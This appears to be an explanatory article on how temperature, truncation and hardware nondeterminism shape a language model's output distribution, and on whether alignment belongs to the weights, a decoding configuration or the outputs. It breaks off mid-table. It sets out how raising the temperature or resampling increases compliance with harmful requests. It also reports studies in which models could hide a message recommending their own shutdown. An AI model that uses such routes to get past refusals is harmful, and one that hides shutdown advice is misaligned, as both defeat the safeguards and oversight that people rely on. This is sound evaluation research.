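# Sampling temperature, decoding settings and inference nondeterminism as part of a language model's disposition

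## How a language model's scores become text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each small piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. To produce a reply, the system also needs a decoding procedure, which turns the probabilities into words. The best known of its settings is temperature, a number that controls how often less likely words are chosen. In many systems, anyone running the model can change the temperature without altering the model. The computers that do the arithmetic also introduce small, unintended variations.

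AI safety researchers call a model aligned when it behaves as its developers and users intend, which includes declining to help with serious harm. They judge this mostly from the text it produces. That text also depends on the decoding settings and, to some degree, the machines running the model, so it is unclear whether "aligned" describes the model alone or the model together with some or all of these.

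### From text to probabilities

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophy paper, "Jackson" is split into "Ja", "ck" and "son". A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens or more. It also has weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards.

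Given an input, the computer multiplies and adds its way through the weights and arrives at one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. That score is the token's logit. Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave them unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.72 times as likely.

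The computation up to this point involves no randomness. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) describe it as a fixed function that, with perfect arithmetic, always gives the same probabilities for the same weights and input.

Text then comes out one token at a time. The decoding procedure picks a token and attaches it to the end of the input, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The loop stops at a special end marker or at a length limit. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of the probabilities at each step, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write as

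$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so one different token early on can change the rest of the reply. For example, the likely words after "Sure" differ from those after "Sorry".

The output distribution gives the probability of each complete response to a prompt, given the model's weights and decoding settings. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can write out the full distribution. Researchers estimate it by generating many responses and counting.

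### Picking a token

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score:

$$y_t = \arg\max_w \, p(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. This does not guarantee the most probable reply overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding goes through A and ends with a reply of probability 0.30, although the best reply through B had 0.36.

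Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy vocabulary, the second token would come up about one time in four.

Both extremes gave poor text in early models. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that looks for the likeliest whole text, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Plain sampling drifted into gibberish, which Holtzman and colleagues blamed on the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together are drawn fairly often. Most decoding settings in use today control how often tokens from this tail are drawn.

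Temperature, written $T$, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

so $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, $T=1$ leaves the learned distribution as it is, and as $T$ approaches 0 nearly all the probability moves to the top token. Values above 1 flatten the distribution. Division by zero has no meaning, so "temperature zero" stands for greedy decoding by convention.

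Truncation rules work differently. They remove some tokens altogether and rescale the rest so that their probabilities again sum to 1. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) puts the common rules side by side as different tests for membership of an "active set" of tokens:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ of most probable tokens whose total reaches a threshold: $\sum_{i \in V^{(p)}} p_i \ge p$. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it because a fixed $k$ is too strict where many words would do and too loose where only one or two would.
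- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's: $p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$. It comes from Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, who recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

On the toy vocabulary, top-k with $k=2$ and top-p with $p=0.9$ both drop the third token and rescale the others to about 0.73 and 0.27. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.0665, so it keeps all three tokens. A dropped token has probability exactly zero at that step, whatever probability the model assigned it. A temperature above zero can make a token very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

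Some systems also offer penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the reply. Computers produce "random" draws from a formula that starts with a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so in principle it gives the same reply. But Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Content generation parameters* says only that a "best effort" is made to repeat a response when the seed is fixed.

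Temperature, truncation, penalties and seed together form the decoding configuration. The person typing the prompt often can't set it. In Anthropic's 2025 reference for software developers, temperature ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 1. According to Anthropic's migration guide for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error.

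### What alignment training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection. They then train it further on example replies written by people, and with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights to make replies that human raters prefer more probable. This further training leaves the softmax and the decoding procedure the same, but it changes the weights and so the logits for any given prompt, making some continuations more probable and others less.

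One large effect of alignment training is to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. In the Llama models they compared, alignment training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply by as much as from 12 to 1.2. They argue that aligned models often respond so little to changes in decoding settings because few plausible tokens are left to exclude. This explanation is sound for typical replies but weaker for rare ones, because they measured with top-p at 0.9, which removes most of the improbable tail before the branching factor is calculated.

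*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reaches a similar view by examining a model's replies. Its experiment drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B-Instruct, an openly available aligned model. The rate of homogenised answers was 28.5 percent at temperature 1 and between 30 and 33.5 percent under three other settings. The paper concludes that the sameness comes from the learned distribution and that other decoding settings cannot undo it. But the three other settings all narrow the distribution further, so a temperature above 1 would have been a better test.

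Safety researchers count refusals, replies that decline to do what the user asked, more often than any other behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two aligned models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7 percent with "I am unable". They also compared each aligned model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at each position in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

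The Llama-2 base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. The base model could already continue a refusal, and safety training mostly made it more likely to start one.

Not all alignment training follows this pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a method for models that write out reasoning before they answer. With this method, the gap between the trained and base models stays high well beyond the opening tokens on safety prompts but very low on general ones. Refusals also no longer come only from the model's own text. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model ships with safety classifiers, which are separate programs that can decline a request.

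### Dispositions and events

A disposition is what a thing would do in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Philosophers' usual example is a glass, which is fragile even if it never breaks. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) calls fragility the disposition, shattering its manifestation, and striking the circumstance that brings it out.

On the simplest definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces through several twentieth-century philosophers, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. A glass inside thick packing material is a well-known counterexample, because it would not break if struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman propose a looser test, on which the glass is fragile if it would break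 in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which something strikes it. This test allows one glass to be more fragile than another, but it leaves open the difficult question of how to count the situations.

Language models suit the looser test fairly well because the output distribution for one prompt and one decoding configuration gives the proportion. For example, a model might refuse a particular request with probability 0.9. A single reply is one sample from that distribution, so it gives only a little evidence about the probability. A model that refuses with probability 0.9 will refuse every time in about 35 percent of ten-reply tests ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), and someone who ran such a test could easily conclude that it always refuses.

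### Two sources of variation

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two unrelated reasons why replies to the same prompt can differ. One is sampling, which is deliberate randomness. It varies which token is picked without changing the model's probabilities, and anyone with access to the settings can turn it off by choosing greedy decoding.

Numerical variation comes from the way computers do arithmetic. They round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which can change with the load on a server. The logits then shift slightly before a token is chosen. Usually this makes no difference. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has probability 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny shift can reverse their order, so that greedy decoding picks "butter" and the rest of the text may differ too. Anthropic's 2025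 reference warns that even temperature 0.0 will not give fully deterministic results. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same problem when people run open-source software on their own hardware. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draws.

Suppose two people download the same weights and each send the same harmful request a hundred times. The first uses greedy decoding and gets a hundred refusals. The second samples at temperature 1 with no truncation and gets ninety-five refusals and five sets of instructions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* describes the effect of a higher temperature in terms of what a model is "disposed to give", which suggests that the two people's models have different dispositions even though their weights are identical.

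In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis discusses a similar puzzle about colour, in which a disc would give him a sensation of yellow. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together form a system with its own disposition. He thought the choice does not matter in easy cases. It does seem to matter for the two downloads, because one person will report that the model is safe and the other will report that it isn't. The developer trained only one set of weights, so it is unclear what it aligned.

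## Three answers to what is aligned: weights, weights with settings, or outputs

The word "aligned" can describe a model's weights, the weights together with one decoding configuration, or the responses that people received. All three uses are natural because developers train weights, testers sample from them under some configuration, and users see only responses. The same model can be aligned in one sense but not in another.

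### A shared notation

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, uses $\theta$ for the weights and $\lambda$ for the decoding settings. The output distribution, $P_{\theta,\lambda}(y \mid x)$, is the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Take a single harmful request $x$, and let $H$ be the set of responses that carry it out. The chance of getting one of them is

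$$h(\theta,\lambda)=\sum_{y\in H}P_{\theta,\lambda}(y\mid x)$$

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's "elicitation probability". A yes-or-no verdict also needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the highest value of $h$ that still counts as aligned. A realistic claim would cover many prompts and many kinds of bad behaviour, with the same formula for each.

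Here $\lambda$ must exclude the seed, although the seed is normally part of the decoding configuration. If $\lambda$ included it, the reply would in principle be fixed, and $h$ could only be 0 or 1. A 2 percent chance of compliance means that about 2 percent of seeds produce compliance.

On the weights answer, alignment is a property of the function that takes a prompt and a configuration and returns an output distribution. With exact arithmetic, the weights determine this whole function. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how language models choose numbers, makes practical use of this. Its method stores the logits from a single run of the model and calculates the probabilities under 29 configurations: seven temperatures with four truncation settings each, plus greedy decoding. None of this requires running the model again. The definition is then that the weights are aligned over a range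 of configurations $\Lambda$ if

$$h(\theta,\lambda)\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } \lambda \text{ in } \Lambda$$

The range has to be stated because some settings erase the differences between models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that as temperature rises without limit, the distribution flattens until all tokens are equally likely. With no truncation, any two models that share a vocabulary would then produce the same output distribution, whatever their training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ replies of 20 tokens by Hydari and Iqbal's count, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A model at that setting would almost never carry out a harmful request or refuse one. It would pass the test above without being aligned in any useful sense.

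*The Alignment Tax* makes a claim of this type when it attributes the sameness of a model's answers to the learned distribution. The claim covers a range of four configurations.

Under the configuration answer, alignment is a property of the weights and one decoding configuration $\lambda_0$ together. The condition is $h(\theta,\lambda_0)\le\varepsilon$, so no range of configurations has to be specified. Changing the temperature gives a new pair, which has to be assessed separately. If $\Lambda$ contains only $\lambda_0$, the weights answer gives the same condition.

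Some researchers treat temperature 1 with no truncation as the model's own configuration. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calls it the "model prior" and reports results at that setting unless it gives another temperature. This setting has a mathematical justification because it leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. But it is still a choice, and a service that runs the model at temperature 0.7 will have a different output distribution.

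On the outputs answer, alignment is a property of the responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ that the system actually produced. If $k$ of them fall in $H$, the condition for alignment is $k/n\le\varepsilon$. This answer is the easiest to check because neither $\theta$ nor $\lambda$ appears in the condition. However, it describes only past events, so it does not attribute a disposition to anything.

### One model, several verdicts

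Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request under greedy decoding but, when sampled without truncation, complies 2 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 12 percent at temperature 2. A company runs it at temperature 1 and tolerates a compliance rate of at most 1 percent. In one week a hundred users make the request, and the model happens to refuse every time.

Over a range that includes all three settings, the weights are not aligned, because 12 percent is far above the tolerance. That verdict would be reversed if the range were restricted to greedy decoding, or if better measurements showed that the rates at temperatures 1 and 2 were really below 1 percent. A favourable verdict over a wide range is easier to overturn, because one bad configuration anywhere in the range is enough. Testing three temperatures does not cover the temperatures in between or any combination with top-p or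 top-k.

Testers also can't calculate the rate of harmful replies at temperature 2 from the 2 percent rate at temperature 1. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* explains that temperature acts on the logits at every position, so the probabilities have to be recomputed step by step along each candidate text. This is practical for a short number, but there are far too many possible harmful replies, so testers have to sample at each temperature they care about.

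One could average over the range instead of requiring every configuration to pass. The equally weighted average of 0, 2 and 12 percent is about 4.7 percent. If 90 percent of requests used greedy decoding and the rest used temperature 1, the average would be 0.2 percent, which passes. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Propensity Inference* when they decided how often to include each feature of their test scenarios. They observe that there is "no canonical choice", because even equal weighting depends on which options someone listed. The same is true of decoding settings. An average is useful when it reflects how people use the model, but it then describes that pattern of use as well as the model's weights.

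If alignment belongs to the weights with their settings, the configuration with greedy decoding is aligned and those at temperature 1 and temperature 2 are not. Only evidence about the same configuration can directly change one of these verdicts, and rarer behaviour takes more samples to detect. At a 2 percent rate, a tester needs 149 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one compliant reply, while at 12 percent, 24 are enough. A tester might therefore raise the temperature to save time, but this would establish a failure at temperature 2 and leave the company's own configuration untested.

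Outside testers can't always choose the configuration. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested greedy decoding from every model it tested, but 33 models rejected or ignored the temperature setting, so each of their responses was a single draw from the provider's own configuration. The paper warns that an isolated error from these models may reflect chance and not "a stable property of the model". An outsider can gather evidence about how such a model behaves under the provider's configuration, perhaps without knowing what that configuration is, but can't test a claim about a range of settings.

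If alignment is a property of outputs, the company's week was aligned because none of the hundred responses complied. Only evidence in the logs could change this verdict, such as a reply labelled as a refusal that in fact contained the instructions. Learning that the true compliance rate is 2 percent would not change it. At that rate, a hundred refusals in a row happen about 13 percent of the time ($0.98^{100}\approx 0.13$), so the company would have been only moderately lucky.

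As evidence about the configuration, the same week's results rule out only rates above about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, so they can't show whether the model is within the 1 percent tolerance. This matters more as use grows, because a 2 percent rate would produce about 20,000 harmful replies in a million such requests. Jones and colleagues warn of this problem for standard evaluations, where a model may give safe responses in a small trial and then reveal dangerous information across billions of requests. They estimate elicitation probabilities for many queries and track how the largest ones grow as the number of queries rises. With this method they could forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. The forecast treats outputs as evidence about the probabilities that produced them, which goes beyond the answer that outputs are what is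 aligned.

### When the bearer is a whole system

Few people use a bare model. A company usually adds instructions of its own, called a system prompt, and often memory, document search and other tools. Researchers call these additions scaffolding. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue for a wider answer, on which alignment in real use belongs to the model, its scaffolding and its surroundings together. They write deployed behaviour as

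$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is the scaffolding and $C$ is the context: the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight.

They support this with two imagined medical services that use identical weights. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before recommending anything. When a patient asks about a drug interaction, the first service answers immediately and the second asks for the missing details. Testing the model alone can't show which service a patient will get.

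This is right about how people usually test. But in principle the weights answer already covers a system prompt, because the system prompt reaches the model as part of its input and only makes the prompt $x$ longer. Someone who tested the weights with both sets of instructions could predict both services. Other parts of a system are harder for the weights answer to cover, such as a filter that blocks a reply after the model has written it.

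Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with three models, four system prompts and 15 questions on medicine, law and technology. Two raters scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer, without knowing which system prompt was in use. On questions that left out needed details, a system prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. The effect of scaffolding therefore depends on the model, so testers can't measure it on one model and add it to every model's score.

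It is unclear where decoding belongs in this scheme. Vishwarupe and colleagues list "decoding behaviour" with weights and post-training objectives as model-level properties "induced by training". But they define $M$ as weights alone, and they don't list temperature or truncation under $S$ or $C$.

Decoding behaviour belongs with the model if the term means how much the model's replies change when someone changes the settings. Alignment training affects this sensitivity by concentrating probability on fewer tokens, and the sensitivity is part of the function that the weights answer describes. But the term could also mean the temperature and truncation in use, which don't belong with the model because they are set by the people who run it rather than by training.

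The argument from the two medical services also applies to decoding. Two services could have the same weights, scaffolding and context, but one could comply with a harmful request six times as often because it runs at temperature 2 instead of 1. The formula needs either a fourth term, $B=f(M,\lambda,S,C)$, or a definition of scaffolding that includes $\lambda$. A separate term seems clearer. When Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation in an AI system, they similarly give decoding its own layer, separate from the model's computation and the assembly of its input.

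The omission also affects how to read the experiment. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, and the other two models ran with their default decoding. Comparing system prompts for one model is fair because its settings stayed the same throughout, but comparing models mixes differences in weights with differences in settings. The difference in settings probably doesn't explain the main result, since a new system prompt can still change a reply under greedy decoding. Claude's improvement was also very consistent, with the top score on all 12 incomplete questions. Still, the finding about GPT-4o was tested only at temperature 0. The paper proposes a six-row form for reporting alignment results, with rows for scaffolding and context but none for decoding settings.

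Under the wider answer, including $\lambda$ can change the verdict on the company's model again. Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks 90 percent of the harmful replies. At temperature 1, users would then receive instructions in response to only 0.2 percent of requests, and the system would pass even though the weights with the same configuration fail. A new filter, system prompt or temperature could each change the verdict. The example also counts against a rule suggested by Vishwarupe and colleagues, that evidence from a lower level gives "only an upper bound" on claims about a higher one. If the bound is meant to apply to scores, their own result with Claude contradicts it, because scaffolding raised the score well above the plain chatbot's.

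### What propensity studies measure

A growing number of studies measure AI "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. A propensity is close to a disposition, so it is useful to see what these studies attribute propensities to.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a propensity as a hidden number $t$ on a scale such as risk aversion (they write it as $\theta$). Each test question has an ideal band from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and a model tends to answer well if its propensity lies inside the band. For instance, a model might have to choose between a red pot with \$100 and a blue pot with \$101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, only a strong preference does. In its basic form, the probability of success is

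$$A\,\sigma\big(a(t-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and $A$ rescales the result so that it peaks at 1. The researchers give a model several hundred questions and find the value of $t$ that best fits its right and wrong answers.

For each model, they kept the questions and scoring the same and changed the system prompt. Seven prompts asked for preferences ranging from extreme in one direction to extreme in the other, and an eighth condition had no system prompt. Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, scored 1.11 towards red with no system prompt, and −2.63 and 2.66 with the two extreme prompts. The score therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and the researchers treat the condition without one as the model's default. They specify no such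 default for sampling, and don't mention temperature, truncation or seed in either the definition or the description of the method.

Temperature would fit naturally into the formula. If a model chooses between two options with a single token, the log-odds are the difference in logits divided by $T$. When only one edge of the band matters, the formula gives log-odds of $a(t-b_l)$, so doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving $a$. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fit only $t$ for each model, so if two models ran at different temperatures, some of the difference in how random their choices were could show up as a difference in propensity.

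*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same authors, extends the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and conformity. It provides 8,376 test questions and explains how to estimate a model's position on each scale by varying the system prompt and scoring the responses. These instructions don't mention a sampling temperature for the model being tested, though the paper gives one of 0.5 for GPT-4o, which wrote the questions.

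Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studied more serious behaviour. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would not want, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. Within these they varied 12 factors, including whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's, whether it faced replacement, and the date on which the scenario took place. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted

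$$P(\text{unsanctioned action})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-c_1(F_1)-\dots-c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}$$

where $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the factors, each $c_i$ is the fitted effect of one factor, and $b$ is a baseline for the model and scenario. None of the 12 factors is a sampling setting. An appendix explains that the team used each provider's default settings, with temperature 1 for all models.

That makes their results clear evidence about one configuration. For example, GPT-5.2 never hid the shutdown message in 978 runs, so at temperature 1 it probably hides the message less than about 0.3 percent of the time across that mix of scenario versions. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they aim to infer "latent properties" of language models, such as a propensity for self-preservation. That aim is closer to the weights answer, and claims about such properties would need results from more than one configuration.

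In a separate check, they repeated some runs 30 times to see how much of the variation their factors could explain. They treated randomness from the sampling temperature and the hardware as irreducible. This is reasonable for a fixed configuration, since no feature of the scenario can predict a random draw. But the amount of randomness depends on the chosen temperature, and greedy decoding would remove most of it.

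Their method could test the effect of temperature by adding it as a thirteenth factor. They measure effects as odds ratios because they consider a rise from 1 to 5 percent much more significant than a rise from 50 to 54. By that measure, the odds for the company's model rise from about 1:49 at temperature 1 to about 3:22 at temperature 2, nearly a sevenfold increase. If the effects of goal conflict or threats stayed roughly the same at every temperature, that would be good evidence that the propensity belongs to the weights. If they grew, shrank or reversed, the propensity would belong to a configuration.

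## What temperature and truncation do to a trained distribution

The company's model complied with a harmful request about 2 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 12 percent at temperature 2. A single choice between two opening tokens is enough to produce rates like these. Suppose the reply can begin only with "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", which leads to compliance. After training, the logit of "Sorry" is 4 higher. The logit gap, meaning the difference between the highest and second-highest logits at a step, is therefore 4. Dividing both logits by $T$ divides the gap by $T$ as well, so the probability of compliance is

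$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(4/T)}$$

| Temperature | Gap after division | Compliance, no truncation | Compliance, top-p 0.95 | At least one compliance in ten draws, no truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.03% | 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 0 | 17% |
| 2 | 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 72% |

At temperature 1, "Sorry" has a probability of 98.2 percent. This exceeds the top-p threshold of 95 percent, so top-p removes "Sure" and only "Sorry" can be sampled. At temperature 2, the probability of "Sorry" falls to 88.1 percent, which is below the threshold, so top-p keeps both tokens.

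The last column matters because users can ask again. Real models behave similarly. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven open models refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies to each at temperature 2. At least one reply was a coherent non-refusal for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts, depending on the model.

The table's figures are for software that applies temperature before truncation, but software packages differ on this order. If truncation came first, top-p would always work on the temperature-1 probabilities and drop "Sure" at every temperature. Two services could therefore both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.95" and have compliance rates of 11.9 percent and zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that people almost always combine temperature with truncation, so this situation is common, and a full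 description of a decoding configuration has to include the order.

### Tokens keep their rank, but responses don't

Temperature can't change how the tokens at a step rank by probability. It turns the odds $p_i/p_j$ between any two tokens into $(p_i/p_j)^{1/T}$, and a number above 1 stays above 1 when raised to a positive power. "Sorry" therefore stays more likely than "Sure" at every temperature, so in this tiny vocabulary compliance can approach 50 percent but never reach it.

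A real vocabulary has many ways to start complying, though. If "Sorry" is 4 logits ahead of each of ten compliant openings, their combined probability is 15.5 percent at temperature 1 and 57.5 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 2 the model complies more often than it refuses, but a tester who checked only the most likely token would miss the change, because that token is still "Sorry".

Whole responses can even swap places when ranked by probability. In the earlier example where greedy decoding missed the most likely reply, the first token was A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Suppose A starts a refusal that can continue in ten equally likely ways, and B starts a set of instructions with only one possible continuation. Each complete refusal then has probability 0.06, and the instructions have probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a refusal, even though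 the instructions are the most likely single response. A user who samples at temperature 1 gets a refusal 60 percent of the time.

All of this is true of the same weights, so "what the model is most likely to say" can mean more than one thing. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) describe greedy decoding as beam search with one beam, and point out that beam search with enough beams finds the most likely response. In this example, switching from greedy decoding to a wide beam would turn a refusal into compliance without any randomness.

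Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.69 and lowers that of the instructions from 0.40 to 0.31. Below a temperature of about 0.18, each of the ten refusals is more probable than the instructions, so the order of the complete responses reverses even though the order of A and B stays the same.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening responses

One might expect temperature 0.5 to square the probability of every complete response and then rescale the results to sum to 1. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this "a common misconception". Squaring whole responses gives what they call a power distribution, here with exponent $\alpha=2$, and it gives a very different result:

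| | Ten refusals together | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 69% | 31% |
| Power distribution, $\alpha=2$ | 18% | 82% |

The difference comes from the order of adding and squaring. Temperature squares the first token's probability, which already includes all ten refusals, so A gets a weight of $(10\times0.06)^2=0.36$. The power distribution squares each refusal's probability separately, so A gets $10\times0.06^2=0.036$. B has a weight of 0.16 either way because it leads to just one response.

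For longer responses, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula. With $\alpha=1/T$, token-by-token temperature gives a response $y$ the probability

$$\frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(y_{<t})}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total that rescales the probabilities at step $t$. These totals depend on what the model has written so far, so different responses have different denominators. The power distribution divides every response by the same number. Zenn and Geiping conclude that no single temperature reproduces the power distribution unless the totals happen to be identical after every possible beginning.

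Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, work out how far apart the two methods are at a given step. The answer depends on how spread out the continuations are after each candidate token. To convert the temperature odds of A against B into the power odds, one multiplies by

$$\frac{\sum_z q_A(z)^{\alpha}}{\sum_z q_B(z)^{\alpha}}$$

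where $q_A(z)$ is the probability of continuation $z$ after A. In the example this is $10\times0.1^2=0.1$ divided by 1, so odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour of refusing become 0.225 to 1. A decoder can't compute this factor from the next-token probabilities alone. It needs to know about the rest of the response, which is why power sampling is expensive.

Truncation distorts the probabilities of whole responses in the same way. If every token of a response survives truncation, the response's probability is divided at each step by the share of probability kept. With top-p at 0.95, that share lies between 0.95 and 1. The probability of a hundred-token response could therefore stay the same, if the model was certain throughout, or rise by a factor of up to 169 ($1/0.95^{100}$). *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of top-k and top-p that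 rescale once for whole responses, which avoids this distortion. In most settings they performed worse than the ordinary versions, so the distortion seems to help text quality.

Neither kind of sharpening is safer in general. In the example, squaring the probabilities of whole responses doubled the compliance rate because the refusals came in many wordings and the instructions in only one. If the instructions had varied and the refusals had not, squaring would have favoured refusal. Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks and found that adjusting a method's settings to produce more probable responses did not reliably make the answers more accurate. They didn't study refusals, but their result is a reason to doubt that a more probable response better represents what the model learned in training.

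### The optimum of alignment training

A standard way to set up alignment training is to reward good responses and charge a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximise for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

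$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is largest when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. Real training only approximates it, because a network with a limited number of weights can't represent every distribution.

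Raising the optimum to the power $1/T$ gives

$$p^*(y)^{1/T}\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\Big)$$

This changes both factors. Setting $T=2$ halves the influence of the reward, as doubling the penalty $\beta$ would, and also flattens the reference model. A high temperature therefore doesn't quite undo alignment training, because that would restore the reference model without flattening it.

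Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, introduced a method that changes only the reward's influence. They raise the ratio of the aligned model to the reference model to a chosen power $w$:

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]^{w}\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\,r(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

At $w=0$ this is the reference model and at $w=1$ the aligned one. Suppose the reference model complies with the request 80 percent of the time, and training brings this down to the 1.8 percent of the two-token example. The compliance rates are then:

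| Reward's influence, relative to training | Set by temperature | Set by realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.03% ($T=0.5$) | 0.008% ($w=2$) |
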